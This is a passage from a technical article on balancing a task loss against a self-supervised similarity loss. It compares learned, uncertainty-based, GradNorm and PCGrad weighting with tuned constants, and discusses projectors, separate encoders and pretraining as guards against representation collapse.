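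The only direct test of increasing λ during language model training found little benefit. Huang and colleagues raised λ linearly throughout training in a version of Semantic Tube Prediction that used a question and its answer as the views. Average accuracy was higher than with a fixed λ, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.265 over five seeds). They were fine-tuning pretrained models, which already had informative representations and so needed less protection at the start.

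### Weights learned by gradient descent

One can also make λ a parameter and train it along with the network. Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*, did this for a text encoder with two losses, cross-entropy on hidden tokens and a cosine loss between predicted and target representations:

L = λ · L_sim + (1 − λ) · L_token, with λ = 1/(1 + e^(−a))

where a is trainable. The derivative of L with respect to λ is L_sim − L_token, so gradient descent raises the weight of whichever loss is smaller. That will usually be the similarity loss. A cosine loss is at most 2, while guessing among this model's 30,522 tokens costs about 10.3. In the worst case the encoder becomes constant, λ approaches 1 and the total approaches zero.

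That did not happen. The encoder had a predictor and a moving-average target, and its effective rank was similar to that of an encoder trained on the token loss alone. Its accuracy on film reviews was also similar, at 67.6% against 68.7%. Boukhari gives no final value for λ but says it converged slowly, which may have helped. At the peak learning rate of 0.00005, the optimiser could move the parameter a by only about 0.5 in 10,000 steps, enough to take λ from 0.5 to 0.62. He suggests that future work try a schedule that starts with most of the weight on the token loss.

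*Uncertainty weighting*, the method of Kendall and colleagues, gives each loss its own trainable weight. It treats the errors on each task as random noise and learns the size of that noise. For a squared error L_i, the contribution to the total is

½ e^(−u) · L_i + ½ u

where u is the logarithm of the estimated noise variance. The second term stops the network from lowering the total simply by setting every weight to zero. Suppose the similarity loss is 0.10 and u starts at 0, which gives a weight of 0.5. The derivative with respect to u is 0.45, so a step with learning rate 0.1 moves u to −0.045 and the weight to 0.52. The weight keeps rising until it reaches 1/(2L_i), which here is 5. For cross-entropy the formula differs slightly, but the weight settles at the same value, 1/(2L_i).

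This rule can strongly favour a loss that collapse makes easy to minimise. If the similarity loss falls to 0.001, its weight approaches 500. Once the weights have adjusted, the total equals half the sum of the logarithms of the losses, plus a constant, and the logarithm of the similarity loss has no lower limit. For the animal classifier, a rise in cross-entropy from 0.50 to the guessing level of 2.30 adds 0.76 to this total. Reducing the similarity loss by a factor of 4.6 offsets that rise, and a collapsing encoder can reduce it by far more.

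The derivation assumes targets whose noise the network can't change, such as measured distances. An encoder that produces its own targets can make the apparent noise arbitrarily small. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017) found in *GradNorm* that, even with ordinary labels, the weights grew too large as the losses fell and training deteriorated after a fast start. An upper limit on the similarity weight would stop it from growing indefinitely, but the limit would also need tuning.

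### Weights set from gradients

GradNorm, the alternative that Chen and colleagues propose, adjusts the weights so that all losses fall at similar rates. It repeats these steps during training:

1. Measure the norm of each weighted gradient at the last layer the losses share, and take the average.
2. Divide each loss by its starting value, then divide these ratios by their average. A high result means that the loss is falling slowly.
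3. Set a target norm for each loss: the average norm times the result of step 2 raised to a power α.
4. Move each weight so that its gradient norm approaches the target, then rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of losses.

Suppose both gradients have norm 5 and both weights are 1. The task loss has fallen to 80% of its starting value and the similarity loss to 20%. The average ratio is 0.5, so step 2 gives 1.6 and 0.4. With α = 1, the target norms are 8 and 2. A plain gradient step with learning rate 0.025 then raises the task weight to 1.125 and lowers the similarity weight to 0.875.

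For joint training, GradNorm adjusts the weights in a safer direction than uncertainty weighting does, because it lowers the weight of a similarity loss that falls unusually fast. This protection depends on α. At α = 0, GradNorm only equalises the gradient norms, so it would raise the similarity weight during a collapse, because the gradient of a squared distance shrinks as representations converge.

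Other methods change the gradients themselves when they conflict. *PCGrad*, from the gradient-surgery paper of Yu and colleagues, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g_task′ = g_task − (g_task · g_sim / ‖g_sim‖²) g_sim

and likewise for g_sim. The update uses the sum of the two results. Du and colleagues instead drop the auxiliary gradient whenever the cosine is negative and otherwise add the two as usual. A recent language-model method, *GTA* (2025), applies a similar gate to text classification, keeping only the reinforcement learning loss when its gradient conflicts with that of the supervised loss.

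The earlier example, with g_task = (−4, −3) and g_sim = (0, 5), shows how the methods differ. In each pair, the first number is the gradient for the response to shape and the second is the gradient for the response to colour. With λ = 4, the similarity gradient becomes (0, 20).

| Method | Combined gradient | Task loss | Response to colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−4, 17) | Rises at a rate of 35 | Shrinks |
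| PCGrad | (−13.6, 12.8) | Falls at a rate of 16 | Shrinks |
| Projecting only the similarity gradient | (−13.6, 9.8) | Falls at a rate of 25 | Shrinks |
| Dropping the similarity gradient | (−4, −3) | Falls at a rate of 25 | Grows |

With either projection, the task loss falls instead of rising because the encoder's response to shape grows faster, but the encoder still loses information about colour. So projection keeps the task loss from rising at each small step but does not preserve every feature the task may need later.

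With two losses, PCGrad is equivalent to reweighting them. At λ = 4, its update points in the same direction as a plain sum with λ = 1.35. At λ = 1, the two gradients have equal norms, and PCGrad's update, (−6.4, 3.2), is the plain sum multiplied by 1.6.

PCGrad can also stall, because both projections are zero when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the two-weight model, this happens whenever the losses conflict, because the encoder has only one weight. Starting from w = 0.1, the encoder never moves, and with a head decay of 0.1 the task error stops at 0.84 however small λ is. Yu and colleagues prove that such stalls are possible but consider them unlikely in practice, since gradients from random batches are almost never exactly opposed.

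Dropping the gradient gives the stronger guarantee. Du and colleagues prove that with small enough steps, training converges to a critical point of the task loss, although possibly more slowly than without the auxiliary loss. However, the collapsed point of the two-weight model is also a critical point of the task loss, so the guarantee doesn't rule out collapse. Noise also weakens the gate, because if the measured cosines are mostly noise around zero, the similarity gradient still gets through in about half the steps.

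Some recent variants address these weaknesses. *GCond* (2025) accumulates gradients over several batches before resolving conflicts, which should make their measured directions less noisy. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies PCGrad to each module of a transformer separately, because the amount of conflict varied substantially between modules.

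### Do these methods beat a tuned constant?

Two large studies from 2022 found that multi-task optimization methods do no better than fixed weights. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate from English into two languages. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which is equivalent to varying a fixed weight, and plotted the loss on one language against the loss on the other. When French was paired with Chinese or German, the results for PCGrad, GradNorm and three other methods all fell on the same curve as the results for fixed weights. The study also plotted the weights used by four methods, and in most runs they barely changed.

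The result was clearer when French was paired with Romanian, which had far less data. Fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results for both languages, while the special methods settled near equal weights and generalised worse.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compares an equally weighted sum of the losses, trained with standard regularisation such as dropout and weight decay, against PCGrad and several other methods on image and robot-control tasks. No method consistently did better than the plain sum. Kurin and colleagues suggest that these methods work partly as regularisers, since several of them can stop before reaching a minimum of the total loss.

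Both studies attribute many earlier gains to poorly tuned baselines. Xin and colleagues found that using a coarse grid of learning rates changed results six to seven times as much as the random seed did. The special methods are also slower. On a face dataset with 40 tasks, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum. The overhead is far smaller with two losses, but computing separate gradients still slowed the translation models from about 12 training steps per second to 5. Using that time to train a larger model instead improved results in both languages.

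The main theoretical objection to fixed loss weights comes from *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), which shows that they cannot reach every possible trade-off when a model is too small to fit all its tasks. In its experiments, specialized optimization methods were better at finding balanced solutions. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) found fixed weights competitive but sometimes less stable. It took those weights from runs of the specialized methods because a full search would have required too much computation. *AutoScale* (2025) starts from the premise that fixed weights usually do at least as well as specialized methods, and tries to find good weights within a single run.

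Results from 2026 haven't settled the question. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. In *TRINITY* (2026), which trains a video model on three losses, the cosines between the losses' gradients were negative early on, then settled near zero, with or without a method for removing gradient conflict.

A tuned constant weight seems better justified for joint training with a similarity loss than in these studies, because only task performance matters in the end. There is no need to reach every trade-off between the losses, and there is only one ratio to search. Seven values of λ, each four times the last, cover the range from 0.001 to 4, and a run at λ = 0 shows whether the similarity loss helps. However, the translation and image benchmarks contained no loss that a constant encoder can satisfy, so adaptive weights that barely changed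 there could change a lot during a collapse.

### What no weighting can change

A constant encoder minimises the similarity loss whatever the value of λ, and a smaller λ only weakens the pull towards it. In the linear example from the start, the response to colour shrank to 2% of its initial size by t = 2 with λ = 1. With λ = 0.01, the same shrinkage takes until t = 200. If the task loss counteracts the shrinkage, a small λ may be enough to keep the feature permanently. If it doesn't, because the feature is irrelevant to the labels or matters for only a few examples, a small λ only delays its disappearance.

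The same is true of adaptive weights, unless they reach zero and stay there. Removing the constant solution requires changing the similarity loss itself, for example by adding a variance penalty or using a frozen target. Alternatively, one can keep the loss as it is and limit which parts of the network its gradients update.

### Separating the losses

With a projector, the similarity loss no longer acts directly on the vector that the task head reads. In the two-weight model, the projector is a single weight p, so L_sim = 2σ²p²w². The similarity loss can now fall because p shrinks, and under gradient flow on this loss alone, w² − p² stays constant. If w starts at 1 and p at 0.5, the projector collapses to zero and the encoder keeps a weight of 0.87. If p starts at 2 instead, the encoder collapses. In this model, the projector prevents the encoder from collapsing only if p starts smaller than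 w.

A projector gives developers less control over the representation. Once the projector's output has collapsed, the similarity loss no longer trains the encoder, and the task head may still receive the variation that the developers wanted to remove. Extra layers can also reduce accuracy directly. When Huang and colleagues added a predictor (a trained linear layer on one branch only) to their similarity loss, accuracy fell in every configuration they tried.

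Using separate encoders fully protects the task representation from collapse caused by the similarity loss. One encoder learns from the task loss, another from the similarity loss, and the head takes their concatenated outputs as input. If the second encoder collapses, the head receives a constant from it but can still use the task encoder's output. But this roughly doubles the computation, and the task encoder no longer learns anything from the unlabelled data.

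How much joint training helps depends on the task. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on indoor scenes, a network trained only to estimate depth had an error of 1.04 metres. Training it jointly on two other tasks reduced the error to 0.94 metres with equal loss weights and 0.93 with GradNorm. For estimating surface orientation, a separate network did best, with an error of 0.169, compared with 0.192 for equal weights and 0.174 for GradNorm.

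Training in sequence keeps one encoder but applies the similarity loss first, in pretraining, and the task loss afterwards. The task stage therefore has no pressure towards collapse. Pretraining has no task loss to counteract that pressure, so the similarity loss needs its own safeguards against collapse.

For photos of disasters from social media, Munia and colleagues found that whether joint training or pretraining worked better depended on the self-supervised method. With rotation prediction, joint training took 1.03 hours instead of 7.88 and was more accurate, at 75.1% against 71.7%. With SimCLR and labels for 10% of the photos, pretraining transferred better to a second disaster dataset, with 80.4% accuracy against 67.7%. The joint runs all weighted the two losses equally, so tuning λ might have narrowed that gap.

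Sequential training also prevents the task loss from influencing which features the encoder keeps during pretraining. If the views differ in colour, pretraining may discard coat colour before any labels are used. Fine-tuning the whole network can restore the feature if enough labels depend on it, but training only a head on the frozen encoder cannot.
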